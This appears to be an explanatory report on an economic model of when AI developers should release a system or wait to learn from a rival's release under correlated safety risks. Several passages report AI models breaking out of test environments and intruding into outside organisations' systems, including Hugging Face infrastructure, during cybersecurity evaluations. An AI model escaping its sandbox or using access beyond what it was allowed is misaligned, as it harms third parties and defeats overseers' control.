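# Learning from a Rival's AI Release When Safety Risks Are Shared

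## The release decision when developers share risks

Companies that develop AI systems have to decide when to release them without knowing for certain that they are safe. Suppose a firm has tested a finished system and found nothing wrong. Such tests miss some faults, so a clean result lowers the estimated risk but doesn't prove the system is safe. Meanwhile, a rival is about to release a similar system. The firm can release its own too, or it can wait, keep testing, and see how the rival's release turns out.

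A firm deciding whether to release an AI system can learn about the risks from its own tests and from a rival's release. Its tests examine the system it plans to release, but under artificial conditions. The rival's release shows how a different system behaves with real users. How much the firm can learn from that release depends on whether the two systems are dangerous for similar reasons. Products that do much the same things for customers can still fail in different ways.

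A firm that waits for this evidence gives up a period of sales, and it may find later that customers have settled on a rival's product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice formally and lists several reasons why an early lead could last. Users' prompts and corrections supply data for improving the product. A developer with a better internal model can program the next one faster. Customers whose AI agents have adapted to their habits would lose that personalization by switching. The strength of these effects is less certain. The paper cites work by Hagiu and Wright (2025) suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker where learning soon levels off or where competitors can get the same data.

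### Why two systems may fail together

Developers of many machine learning applications have converged on the same methods, a trend that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) calls "homogenization." The paper describes this convergence as deepening over thirty years. From the 1990s, one generic learning algorithm could serve many tasks. With deep learning, around 2010, one network architecture could serve many tasks too. After 2018, researchers began to share the trained model itself, adapting a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) to their own purposes. Any flaw in the foundation model then passes to everything built on it.

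That kind of inheritance links firms that adapt the same base model. Two developers that each train their own base model inherit nothing from each other this way. They are linked more loosely, by similar architectures, published methods, and training data that overlap because much of the material is public. Choi and colleagues assume that the risks of two competing developers are correlated because of homogenization. The assumption is plausible, but it covers more than the example behind it, which concerned language systems adapted from a handful of models such as BERT and T5.

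There is some evidence on the effects of sharing components. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examined whether systems with common components give bad outcomes to the same individuals and groups. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the model was adapted. The study used fairness benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic faults in general-purpose AI. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. It compares this to growing a single crop, which an unexpected shock can severely harm, and shows that relying on one algorithm can make decisions worse overall even without a shock.

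Developers can also share risks through a common supplier. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left a route to the open internet. Meta disclosed a breach the following week, and a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same" issue, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that by September Irregular was describing breaches at four developers, including Google and OpenAI, as one issue. The breaches happened in testing, before customers were involved, and the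 configuration error was in the testing environment. Still, these competitors shared a weakness that comparing their models would not have revealed.

Shared risk in this sense differs from a shared disaster. Two systems share a risk when a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. The harm from either flaw may stay fairly local, so the other developer can still learn from it. A shared disaster hurts everyone, whichever firm causes it. This difference is decisive for learning, because a failure is evidence only for a developer that can still act on it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a shared disaster, with firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a risk of "doom". In a large enough market, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Either danger can exist without the other. Two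 systems with nothing in common might each be capable of a global catastrophe, while two nearly identical chatbots might share a flaw that leads only to a recall.

### The two-period model

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms, each with one system that is either safe or unsafe. At the start nobody knows which. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its system or waits. Early release reveals whether a system is safe, because an unsafe one is certain to cause a catastrophic event in the period of its release. Everyone learns of the event, and the firm then withdraws the system without further damage. A firm that waits spends the first period on beta testing, which exposes some unsafe systems and never flags a safe one. In the second period it decides whether to release, knowing its own test result and, if the rival released early, the outcome of that release. It doesn't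 see the result of any test the rival ran.

The results depend on seven quantities. Money amounts are multiples of the profit a safe product earns in one period when it has no competitors.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | prior risk | probability, before any evidence, that a firm's system is unsafe |
| ρ | risk correlation | how closely the safety of the two systems goes together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) |
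| β | detection rate | probability that pre-release testing exposes an unsafe system |
| k | first-mover share | share of the second-period market that a firm keeps if it released safely before its rival; between one half and 1 |
| L | liability | what an unsafe release costs the firm |
| D | social harm | what an unsafe release costs society in all; at least as large as L |
| δ | later-period weight | how much second-period payoffs count relative to first-period payoffs |

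If both firms release in the same period, each takes half of the profit from a safe product or bears half of the liability for an unsafe one. If one firm releases a safe system first and its rival releases a safe one in the second period, the first firm keeps a share k and the second gets 1 − k. If the early system proves unsafe, its maker leaves the market, and a rival that waited can take all of it. In this model, then, a competitor's catastrophe does not hurt the other firm and may even benefit it, which is one reason not to read the model as an account of shared disaster.

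If each system has a prior risk λ of being unsafe and the correlation between the two risks is ρ, the probability that both are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). At a prior risk of 20 per cent, that comes to 4 per cent when the risks are independent, 12 per cent at a correlation of one half, and 20 per cent when the two systems are always safe or unsafe together. Each firm's own risk stays at 20 per cent in all three cases. The tests err independently, so when both systems are unsafe, both tests miss with probability (1 − β)². That assumption seems optimistic for firms that hire the same outside tester, because a blind spot in the tester's methods would give both of them a clean test.

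The loss from waiting is easiest to see when there is no rival. In an illustrative case, the prior risk is 20 per cent, the liability is 5 and the two periods have equal weight. A firm that releases early expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. It continues in the second only if the system has proved safe, which adds an expected 0.8 and brings the total to 0.6. A firm that waits earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it releases after a clean test and expects 0.8 minus the liability from unsafe systems that the test missed, 0.2 × (1 − β) × 5, where β is the test's detection rate. The two plans have the same expected payoff when β is 80 per cent.

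With a weaker test, this firm does better to release early, even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because the release is itself a test that misses nothing. If the result is bad, the firm pays L, and other people bear any part of the total harm, D, that exceeds L.

When a firm has a rival, waiting may give it a second piece of evidence that it didn't have to produce itself, but it also risks entering a market where even a safe product can win only 1 − k.

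Choi and colleagues issued the model as a Toulouse School of Economics working paper in May 2026, and they estimate none of its quantities from data on AI. For the general case, they set both the liability L and δ to 1. For most of the two-firm analysis, they also assume that a release lasting a single period would lose money on average, or (1 − λ) − λL < 0, because otherwise each firm would release early whatever its rival did. Together these choices restrict the general case to a prior risk λ above one half, meaning systems that are more likely unsafe than safe, and few developers would accept that description of their products. A higher liability relaxes the condition. With L at 5, any prior risk above one in six satisfies it. The model can show the direction of an effect, such as how a larger first-mover share changes the temptation to release early, but its thresholds are not forecasts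 about any company. Even the direction of an effect holds only for identical firms that cannot spend money on making their systems safer.

### What a firm can observe about its rival

A firm might observe that its rival released an AI system, that the rival held back, or how a release turned out. The phrase "learning from each other" can refer to any of these, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

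A release shows that the rival's managers thought it worth doing, perhaps because they tested thoroughly and found nothing, or because the prize was large enough for them to take the risk. In the model, an early release carries no information about safety, since both firms start from the same prior risk and choose before either has a test result. Real developers usually test first, so a rival's release may be weak evidence that a similar system is safe, but its strength depends on the rival's standards, which outsiders can seldom check.

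A rival's decision to hold back is harder to interpret. The rival may have found a fault that the firm's own system shares, its product may be unfinished, or it may be waiting for another firm to go first. Economists have studied races in which each firm receives a private signal about a risky project before it invests. Choi and colleagues treat one such study, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), as an extreme case of their own model, in which risk is perfectly correlated and the winner takes the whole market. A competitor's delay can be a warning when firms hold private signals, but not in the two-period model, where a firm that waits in the first period has not yet seen its test result.

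In the model, a firm learns from how its rival's release turned out, which does not depend on what the rival's managers believed. This outcome is clear evidence because the model makes the strong assumption that every unsafe system fails publicly in the period of its release. A first period without a failure therefore proves that the rival's system is safe. Actual faults may take longer to appear, or the developer may not disclose them. Let visibility (v) be the probability that rivals learn a release is unsafe, if it is, before they must decide. The basic model sets v to 1. If v is lower, a firm that sees no failure cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one whose failure has not yet become public.

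A rival's failure can also prompt a developer to look for similar problems in its own systems, a benefit that a revised probability does not capture. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found the three breaches involving Irregular. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software vulnerability, while Anthropic's had a path to the internet that should not have been there. Despite these different causes, the disclosure gave Anthropic's staff a reason to look and something to look for. These failures happened in testing, though, and a release exposes a system to far more people before anyone discovers a problem.

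One view is that firms will wait for each other to release, because whoever goes first takes the risk of finding out whether the shared technology is safe, while the others learn from the release without taking that risk. Another is that firms will release early, because a safe first mover keeps most of the later market and every firm fears coming second. Critics of both views hold that a release is a poor test of safety, because a fault may not show in time, or a dangerous one, because the harm may be too great to justify the lesson.

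Much of this disagreement is about facts. If different developers' systems fail in different ways, a developer gains little by waiting for a rival's result. If testing before release catches nearly every problem, developers learn little more from the release itself. Free-riding also requires that competitors learn of failures early enough, and in enough detail, to change their plans. A developer also has to weigh the benefit of waiting against the business a safe product would lose by arriving second.

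## What a rival's result reveals about one's own system

A firm gains from waiting for a rival's release only if the outcome changes what the firm should believe about its own system and the new belief changes what the firm does. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the change in belief depends on the prior risk λ and the risk correlation ρ. The firm's own test, which has detection rate β, may strengthen the evidence from the rival's release or contradict it.

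### From the rival's system to one's own

Suppose each firm's system has a prior risk of 60 per cent and the risk correlation is 0.5. This high risk fits the model's general case, but the arithmetic is the same at any level of risk.

Among 1,000 pairs of firms in this position, both systems would be unsafe in 480 pairs, by the earlier formula λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). The probability that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), which gives 280 pairs. In the other 240 pairs, one system is safe and one is not. The probability that a particular firm's system is unsafe while its rival's is safe is λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ), or 0.12.

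| | Rival's system safe | Rival's system unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's system safe | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Firm's system unsafe | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the risks were independent, each of the two cells where the systems differ would hold 240 pairs. A correlation of 0.5 moves half of those pairs into the cells where the systems match.

If the rival releases early and its system proves safe, the firm is in one of the 400 pairs in the "safe" column. Its own system is unsafe in 120 of them, so its risk has fallen to 30 per cent. In symbols, this is λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) divided by 1 − λ, or λ(1 − ρ). If the rival's system causes a catastrophe, the firm is in one of the other 600 pairs. Its own system is unsafe in 480 of those, so its risk has risen to 80 per cent, or λ + ρ(1 − λ).

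The firm's estimate differs by 50 percentage points between the two outcomes, and this difference always equals the correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, the firm learns nothing from the rival's result. At ρ = 1, the firm's own system is certain to be safe if the rival succeeds and unsafe if the rival fails. Between these extremes, how much the firm learns depends on how similar the developers' failures are, which has to be measured.

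Before the firm sees the rival's result, it should expect its risk estimate to stay the same on average. A success has a probability of 40 per cent and would lower the estimate to 30 per cent, while a failure has a probability of 60 per cent and would raise it to 80 per cent. The weighted average is 60 per cent, the same as the original estimate. Watching a rival helps the firm tell whether it is in a good position or a bad one, but doesn't make its system any safer.

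A rival's success lowers a developer's estimate of its own risk by ρλ and a failure raises it by ρ(1 − λ), so the less expected outcome changes the estimate more. Suppose a developer thinks its product is probably safe, with a prior risk of 20 per cent and the same correlation. A rival's success lowers its estimate only to 10 per cent, while a failure raises it to 60. The developer learns little from a success because it already expected one. Any benefit from watching the rival therefore comes mostly from the chance of a warning.

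The same reasoning applies to weaker evidence about a rival. When new evidence changes the firm's estimate of the risk from the rival's system, its estimate for its own system moves in the same direction by ρ times as much. If the rival published a clean result from a test with a 70 per cent detection rate, the rival's estimated risk would fall from 60 per cent to 31, and the firm's own from 60 to just under 46. This never happens in the model, because firms keep their test results private. A published test that exposed a fault would be as informative as a failed release, since both prove the rival's system unsafe, but it need not hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

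Real developers usually test a system before releasing it. A firm that knows its rival has done so can already lower its estimate of its own system's risk to about 46 per cent on the day of the release. The estimate then moves to 30 per cent if the rival's system succeeds or 80 per cent if it fails, exactly as before, because the earlier test adds nothing once the firm knows whether the rival's system is safe. However, a failure is now less likely (31 per cent instead of 60), and a success lowers the estimate by less.

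### Adding the firm's own test

The waiting firm also has its own test result. If the test found a fault, the firm does not release its system even if its rival has succeeded, since the test never flags a safe system. A clean result is less conclusive, because a fraction 1 − β of unsafe systems also pass.

The update is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A clean test multiplies these odds by 1 − β, where β is the test's detection rate. If the risk is 60 per cent, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A clean test with a detection rate of 70 per cent multiplies them by 0.3, giving odds of 0.45 and a risk of 31 per cent. In terms of probabilities, a clean test changes a risk r to r(1 − β)/(1 − βr). The firm can set r to λ if it knows nothing about the rival, λ(1 − ρ) after the rival succeeds, or λ + ρ(1 − λ) after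 the rival fails.

| What the firm has learned from the rival | Risk before its own test | After a clean test, β = 0.7 | After a clean test, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 31% | 23% |
| The rival's release was safe | 30% | 11% | 8% |
| The rival's release was unsafe | 80% | 55% | 44% |

Economists use the same rule for other kinds of learning from the absence of bad news. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) analyses choices that sometimes produce bad news if they are poor and never do if they are good. Each time such a choice produces no bad news, the logarithm of the odds that it is good rises by the same amount. Multiplying the odds of danger by 1 − β after a clean test is the same operation, so a second clean test would count as much as the first, provided the two tests missed faults independently.

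In the example, a rival's safe release cuts the odds that the firm's system is unsafe from 1.5 to about 0.43. A clean test result would cut them as much if the test had a detection rate of 71 per cent. A firm whose own test catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems therefore learns about as much from one safe release by its rival as from a second, independent clean result on that test. In general, the equivalent detection rate is ρ/[1 − λ(1 − ρ)].

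Multiplying the odds this way relies on the model's assumption that the two firms' tests err independently. If the tests share a blind spot, the failure of a rival system that tested clean before release also gives the firm reason to trust its own clean test less, so the table understates the remaining risk.

The detection rate also has to apply to the fault that matters, under the conditions in which people will use the system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires, among other things, that the test inputs represent those in deployment and that the system pass because it is safe, not because it has learned to pass. If a test could not have found a particular fault, its β for that fault is zero, and a clean result does not change the odds that the fault is present.

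### When a clean test follows a rival's failure

The bottom row of the table is the difficult one, because the firm's own test is reassuring but the rival's experience is alarming. Which should count for more depends on whether the firm wants to know if it has more reason to worry than it did at the start, or if it should release.

Of the 1,000 pairs, 600 have a rival whose system is unsafe. The firm's own system is safe in 120 of these and unsafe in 480. Safe systems always pass the test, so a clean result rules out only unsafe cases. If the test misses 180 of the 480 unsafe systems, a clean result leaves 300 cases, of which 180, or 60 per cent, are unsafe. This is the same risk the firm started with. Such a test has a detection rate of 62.5 per cent. With a better test, a clean result outweighs the rival's failure, and the firm ends up less worried than it began. Choi and colleagues prove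 that, in general, this happens when the detection rate β is greater than ρ/[λ + ρ(1 − λ)].

Even if a firm is less worried than before, a release is worthwhile only if the risk is low enough. At risk r and liability L, the expected payoff from a release is (1 − r) − rL, which is positive only when r is below 1/(1 + L). With L = 1, the risk must be below one half, so there must be fewer unsafe cases than safe ones. The test must therefore miss fewer than 120 of the 480 unsafe systems, which requires a detection rate above 75 per cent.

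A firm whose test catches between 62.5 and 75 per cent of unsafe systems is therefore reassured but still doesn't release. If the test catches 70 per cent, the risk falls from 60 to 55 per cent, but the firm would lose money on average by releasing at either level of risk. If the test catches 80 per cent, the risk falls to 44 per cent, and the firm releases even though a similar system has just caused a catastrophe.

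Unlike the 62.5 per cent figure, the 75 per cent figure depends on liability. If an unsafe release cost the firm 5 instead of 1, the risk would have to be below one in six to justify a release. After a rival's failure, a clean test could lower the risk that far only if the test catches more than 95 per cent of unsafe systems. For the firm with a prior risk of 20 per cent and the same liability of 5, a clean test offsets the rival's failure if it catches about 83 per cent of unsafe systems, and justifies a release if it catches about 87 per cent.

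When liability is low, a firm can expect to profit from releasing a system even after good evidence that it is more dangerous than the firm first thought. Suppose the firm with a 20 per cent prior risk would lose only 1 from an unsafe release. After a rival's failure and a clean test of its own system, it would profit on average from a release if its test caught at least 34 per cent of unsafe systems. At that threshold, the remaining risk would be just under one half, more than twice the firm's original estimate. Choi and colleagues largely set this case aside because both firms would release early at such a low risk and liability. But a firm that had waited for some other reason, perhaps because its product was unfinished, could still face it.

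One can also ask how similar two systems have to be before a failure of one should stop the release of the other. For a firm with a clean test, the paper's condition for releasing despite the rival's failure is

ρ < [1 − λ − λL(1 − β)] / [(1 − λ)(1 + L(1 − β))].

With the prior risk at 60 per cent and liability at 1, a firm whose test catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems should stay out after a rival's failure if the correlation is above 0.42. This threshold rises to 0.58 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and to 0.77 at 90 per cent. A firm with a better test depends less on its rivals' experience, so the systems have to be more alike before that experience should change its decision. A perfect test makes the rival's result irrelevant, while under perfect correlation no imperfect test can outweigh a rival's failure.

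### Evidence that can't change the decision

A rival's result can greatly change a firm's estimate of its own risk without changing its decision. Suppose the firm's test catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and finds no problem with the firm's own. The rival's failure then raises the probability that the firm's system is unsafe from 23 per cent to 44 per cent. If the firm would release at either probability, it gains nothing from learning of the failure.

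In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) consider a company evaluating an AI agent already in use. A finding has no value to the company exactly when the best repair would be the same whatever the finding was. The underlying principle goes back to work on statistical decisions in the 1950s. Likewise, a rival's result has no value to a company deciding whether to release its own system when the best choice is the same whether the rival succeeds or fails.

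With a 70 per cent detection rate, the rival's result does matter. In 264 of the 1,000 pairs, the rival's system is unsafe and the firm's own test is clean. The firm's system is safe in 120 of these and unsafe in 144, so releasing in all of them would gain 120 and lose 144. Staying out avoids this net loss of 24, an average per pair of 0.024 times the profit that a safe product earns in one period without competitors. The value of the rival's evidence falls steadily as the test improves, from 0.12 at a detection rate of 50 per cent to zero at 75 per cent.

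All of this value comes from the rival's failures. For most of their analysis, Choi and colleagues assume that if neither firm has released early, each will release in the second period after a clean test and stay out otherwise (Assumption 2). They prove that, under this assumption, a firm with a clean test always finds it worthwhile to release after a rival's success, because it would have released on its test result alone and the success only makes it more confident. A firm whose own test found a fault stays out whatever happened to the rival. The rival's result can therefore change the second-period decision only when the firm's test is clean and the rival has failed.

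Assumption 2 requires a better test than a lone firm would need. In the example, a lone firm could profit from releasing after a clean test once the test's detection rate passed 33 per cent. With two firms, the rate must be at least 44 per cent. At 40 per cent, a lone firm would expect to gain 0.04, while each of two firms following the same rule would expect to lose a little over 0.01. The difference arises because the safety of the two firms' systems is correlated. If a firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm has to share the market. If its system is unsafe, the rival's probably is too, but the rival's test may have found the fault and prevented that system's release, leaving the firm to bear the whole liability.

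Whether a rival's success or its failure is the useful news depends on what the firm would have done without it. With a much weaker test, success becomes the useful news. If the detection rate is only 30 per cent, a clean test leaves the firm at a risk of 51 per cent, slightly too high to release. A rival's success would lower this to 23 per cent and lead the firm to release, while a rival's failure wouldn't change its decision. This case lies outside Assumption 2, and the paper does not pursue it, on the grounds that so weak a test hardly affects firms' decisions. But it describes a firm that can't learn much from its own tests and needs to see another firm succeed before it will release.

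A rival's failure that doesn't change a firm's release decision can still be useful if it prompts a search for similar faults, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic. In Zhang and Esposito's framework, a company that has time for only one repair benefits from knowing which of two failings is worse, even if it was going to repair something anyway. A rival's failure would be more valuable than it is in the model if news of the failure included enough technical detail to direct a repair.

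### When a failure may not show

So far, visibility v has been 1, as in the basic model. The calculation below, for lower values, is this report's own extension, although it uses joint probabilities from Choi and colleagues.

Let v be 0.5, so that half of all unsafe releases show themselves in time. Of the 600 pairs with an unsafe rival, 300 now produce a visible failure. The other 300 look just like the 400 pairs in which the rival is safe. A firm that sees a quiet release knows only that it is somewhere among these 700. Its own system is unsafe in 120 of the pairs with a safe rival and in 240 of those with a hidden failure, which makes 360 out of 700, or 51 per cent. In symbols, with μNS = λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) for the pairs in which only the firm's own system is unsafe and μNN = λ² + ρλ(1 − λ) for those in which both are, the risk after a quiet release is

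[μNS + μNN(1 − v)] / (1 − λv).

If failures always show, this gives 30 per cent, as before. If they never show, it gives 60 per cent, and the firm has learned nothing.

The reassurance falls faster than visibility. When visibility drops from 100 to 80 per cent, the risk after a quiet release rises from 30 to 42 per cent, which removes more than a third of the reassurance. At 50 per cent visibility, more than two thirds is gone. A quiet release is equivalent to a clean test of the rival's system with detection rate v, and the firm can apply only a fraction ρ of the result to its own system. A visible failure still raises the risk to 80 per cent, whatever the level of visibility, because this extension, like the original model, has no false alarms.

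Failures can go unseen for ordinary reasons. Zhang and Esposito note that only some of the users who meet a failure complain, and that this share can change as the users change, so fewer complaints may mean a better product or just customers who complain less. A rival usually can't see the complaints. Sometimes even those harmed don't know about the failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions by its models. The earliest intrusion dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, and until then a competitor would have seen nothing wrong.

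A firm that can't see its rival's results may be able to learn from what the rival does next. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies a game in which two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and each sees the other's choices but not the payoffs. The risky option sometimes pays if it is good and never pays if it is bad. A player who tries it and gets nothing becomes more pessimistic about it, by the same kind of calculation that makes a developer more optimistic after a clean test. The other player has to infer the result from whether the first tries again. A developer could likewise watch whether a competitor expands, restricts or withdraws a product. These are weaker clues than a public failure, since a company may also restrict a product to save money, or keep selling one it has doubts about.

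Even a well-observed success may not stay relevant. The model assumes that each system's safety is fixed at the start, but developers keep changing their products. Zhang and Esposito studied a deployed AI agent that interviews job applicants and found that its measured reliability shifted even between recorded software updates. They estimate that about five weeks after an evaluation, the uncertainty in a forecast based on it was as large as the biggest change they had seen around an update. The estimate is imprecise and concerns a single product, but it suggests that a firm may not learn much from a rival's good record in the spring about the version on sale in the autumn, let alone about its own system.

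In the example, low visibility causes harm by hiding warnings from the firm, and it doesn't make the firm more cautious. When v is 0.5 and the firm's system has passed a test that catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems, the risk that its system is unsafe is 24 per cent after a quiet release by the rival. With full visibility the risk would be 11 per cent, but the firm releases in either case because both figures are well below one half. A visible failure would have kept the firm out of the market in 264 of the 1,000 pairs. In half of these the failure stays hidden, and the firm releases in all 132, with an unsafe system in 72 of them.

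## The view that developers will wait for a rival to go first

A developer has the strongest reason to let a rival release first when their systems are very similar. By waiting, it can learn from the rival's release nearly everything it would have learned from its own, and it can still sell a safe product afterwards. If every developer reasons this way, competition leads to too few early releases.

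### How free-riding delays experiments

Economists worked out much of this logic in the 1990s for investors. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study firms that learn from each other's decisions to invest. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, set it in a recession. Some firms have a risky project that is profitable on average, and each knows only about its own. The more firms have such projects, the more likely returns are to have recovered across the economy. A firm can invest now, or wait and see how many others do. But if every firm waits, none of them learns anything and the recession continues.

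In the equilibrium where all firms behave alike, either they all invest immediately or each invests with the probability that makes investing now as attractive as waiting. In both cases, a firm expects to earn what it would by investing immediately without seeing what the others do. Delay cancels out whatever the firms might have gained by learning from each other.

Having more firms doesn't solve the problem. Chamley and Gale find that, beyond some number, additional firms only increase the number that delay. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. According to Ohio State University's notes, a collapse can happen even when returns are high.

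Firms in this model see that others have invested, but not how the investments turned out. In Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), by contrast, players learn from the results of each other's experiments. Each player chooses repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one of unknown quality. Because everyone learns from one player's experiment, each player has less reason to experiment.

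Bolton and Harris also identify an "encouragement effect" that works against free-riding. A player who experiments today may prompt others to experiment sooner, and then learns from their results too. A developer might release a system early partly for this reason. If the release went well, rivals would follow with similar systems, and the developer could learn from their experience before building its next one.

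How much this helps depends on what an experiment reveals. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) study a risky option that pays only if it is good, as in the earlier game with private payoffs. In their model, the option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and all the players see every payout, so a single payout proves to them all that the option is good.

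Suppose a good risky option pays twice as much as the safe one on average, and the players discount the future at the same rate at which payouts arrive. Under the formula in an earlier version of the article, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), a single player would keep trying the risky option until its estimated probability of being good fell to one third. Two players who cared about their combined payoff would continue until it fell to 25 per cent, and ten until it fell to about 8 per cent, because each result would benefit more players. But any number of players who act separately and follow the same strategy would all stop at one third. If they started at 50 per cent and saw no payout, two players would do about 63 per cent of the experimenting that would be best for them jointly, and ten would do about 29 per cent.

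This game has no encouragement effect, in which one player's experiment makes others more likely to experiment and that player then learns from their results. Here only a payout could bring the others back to the risky option, and after a payout there is nothing left to learn. The same is true of Choi and colleagues' two-period model when risks are perfectly correlated, because one release shows whether both systems are safe. The effect can be stronger if a release leaves some doubt and the developers have more releases to come. That seems closer to how AI developers operate, so the simplest models probably overstate free-riding by leaving the effect out.

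Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, gives another reason to expect less waiting. When exploration creates public knowledge that speeds up further discoveries, innovators have more reason to explore because better innovations will follow, and Li finds that this can substantially reduce free-riding. The effect would apply to a release that taught developers how to build better systems, but less obviously to one that only showed whether an existing system was safe.

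### A game in which each firm wants the other to go first

In the two-period model, free-riding is easiest to see when the risk correlation is 1. Suppose the prior risk is 60 per cent, the liability is 1, the two periods count equally, and a safe early firm keeps 60 per cent of the later market.

If both firms release early, together they expect to lose 0.20 in the first period, because the systems are safe with probability 0.4 and unsafe with probability 0.6. They continue in the second period only if the systems are safe, which adds an expected 0.40. Each firm gets half of the net gain of 0.20, or 0.10. If only one firm releases early, it bears the whole expected first-period loss of 0.20 and then earns 60 per cent of the 0.40, which leaves it with 0.04. The firm that waited earns the remaining 0.16 and takes no risk.

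If both firms wait, each must rely on its own test. When the systems are unsafe, the firms avoid an accident only if both tests find the fault, because each firm keeps its result private and a rival whose test finds nothing will release. At a detection rate of β, their combined payoff is 0.4 − 0.6(1 − β²), so each firm expects −0.10 + 0.3β².

| What the firms do in the first period | Payoff to each firm | Combined payoff |
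|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One releases early, one waits | 0.04 to the early firm, 0.16 to the other | 0.20 |
| Both wait, β = 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Both wait, β = 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| Both wait, β = 0.9 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

If its rival releases early, a firm does better to wait, whatever the tests' detection rate, because waiting yields 0.16 and releasing early yields 0.10. If the rival waits, the firm's best choice depends on the detection rate.

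With a detection rate of 60 per cent, a firm expects a profit of 0.04 if it alone releases early and 0.008 if both wait. Exactly one firm releases early. At 70 per cent, each firm expects slightly more profit if both wait than if it alone releases early, so neither releases early. Their combined profit is then less than half of what an early release by either of them would have brought. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. At 90 per cent, both firms still wait, but waiting now also gives them the highest combined profit. Both firms start to wait at a detection rate of about 68 per cent, and waiting starts to give the highest combined profit at about 82 per cent.

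A better test can reduce the firms' combined profit. When the detection rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the test becomes good enough to make each firm unwilling to go first, but it is still a poor substitute for a release. Whether society would want the early release is a separate question, because combined profit excludes any harm to others beyond what the firms pay in liability.

The result also depends heavily on the firms keeping their test results secret. If they shared them, then with perfect correlation a fault found in either system would rule out both, so an accident would require both tests to miss. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, the combined payoff from waiting would rise from 0.094 to 0.346, well above the 0.20 from releasing early. Even at 60 per cent it would be 0.304. In this example, the firms lose more by keeping their findings from each other than by failing to release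 early. The paper's joint-profit benchmark leaves out this possibility because the firms in it can coordinate the timing of their releases but can't exchange test results.

### Who goes first?

At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the model predicts that one firm will release early, but not which one. The firms are identical and choose at the same time, and each would prefer to wait while the other releases, because the firm that waits earns four times as much. They could agree to both release early and split the profit evenly, but the agreement would be hard to keep because either firm could gain 0.06 by breaking it.

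Choi and colleagues analyse the first period only for firms that make a definite choice. Two identical firms that can't communicate may each be unsure what the other will do. One can model this by having each firm release early with the same probability, p. Releasing early then has an expected value of 0.10p + 0.04(1 − p), and waiting has one of 0.16p + 0.008(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.35.

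With that probability, neither firm releases early about 43 per cent of the time, exactly one does about 45 per cent of the time, and both do about 12 per cent of the time. Each firm's expected profit is about 0.06, against an average of 0.10 if they could settle who goes first. Free-riding can therefore cause too little early release even where the model also has equilibria in which one firm is certain to go ahead and no profit is lost.

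If firms face this kind of choice repeatedly, they can take turns. In Keller and colleagues' two-player game, eventually only one player at a time is willing to experiment. From then on, the players have to swap the roles of experimenter and free-rider at least once, and they experiment faster when they share the burden more equally. If they swap endlessly, over smaller and smaller experiments, they can get close to the efficient amount of experimenting, but they still experiment too slowly.

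Developers that often update their products could similarly take turns going first with new capabilities. Taking turns would be harder with a single release that might cause a catastrophe. A developer could start with a few customers, but that may not expose a fault that appears only in wide use.

### When the systems are less alike

Assuming perfect correlation makes the incentive to free-ride look stronger than it would usually be. If the detection rate is 70 per cent and everything else in the example except the correlation stays the same, a firm whose rival releases early gains by waiting only if the correlation is above about 0.76.

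At a correlation of 0.5, for instance, a firm expects a payoff of 0.16 if both release early and 0.10 if it waits while its rival releases early. Both firms might still wait, because a firm expects 0.07 from releasing early alone, slightly less than if both wait. This differs from free-riding because each firm would release early if it were confident that the other would too, so exchanging assurances might be enough to get both to do so. Under perfect correlation, by contrast, an assurance that the rival will release early gives a firm a reason to wait.

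A lower correlation also makes it more useful for both firms to release. Choi and colleagues prove that two early releases always bring at least as much combined profit as one, and more unless correlation or testing is perfect (Lemma 7). The first-period profit is the same either way, because two firms that release together share one market and one liability. Any extra profit comes later, from what the firms learn from the second release.

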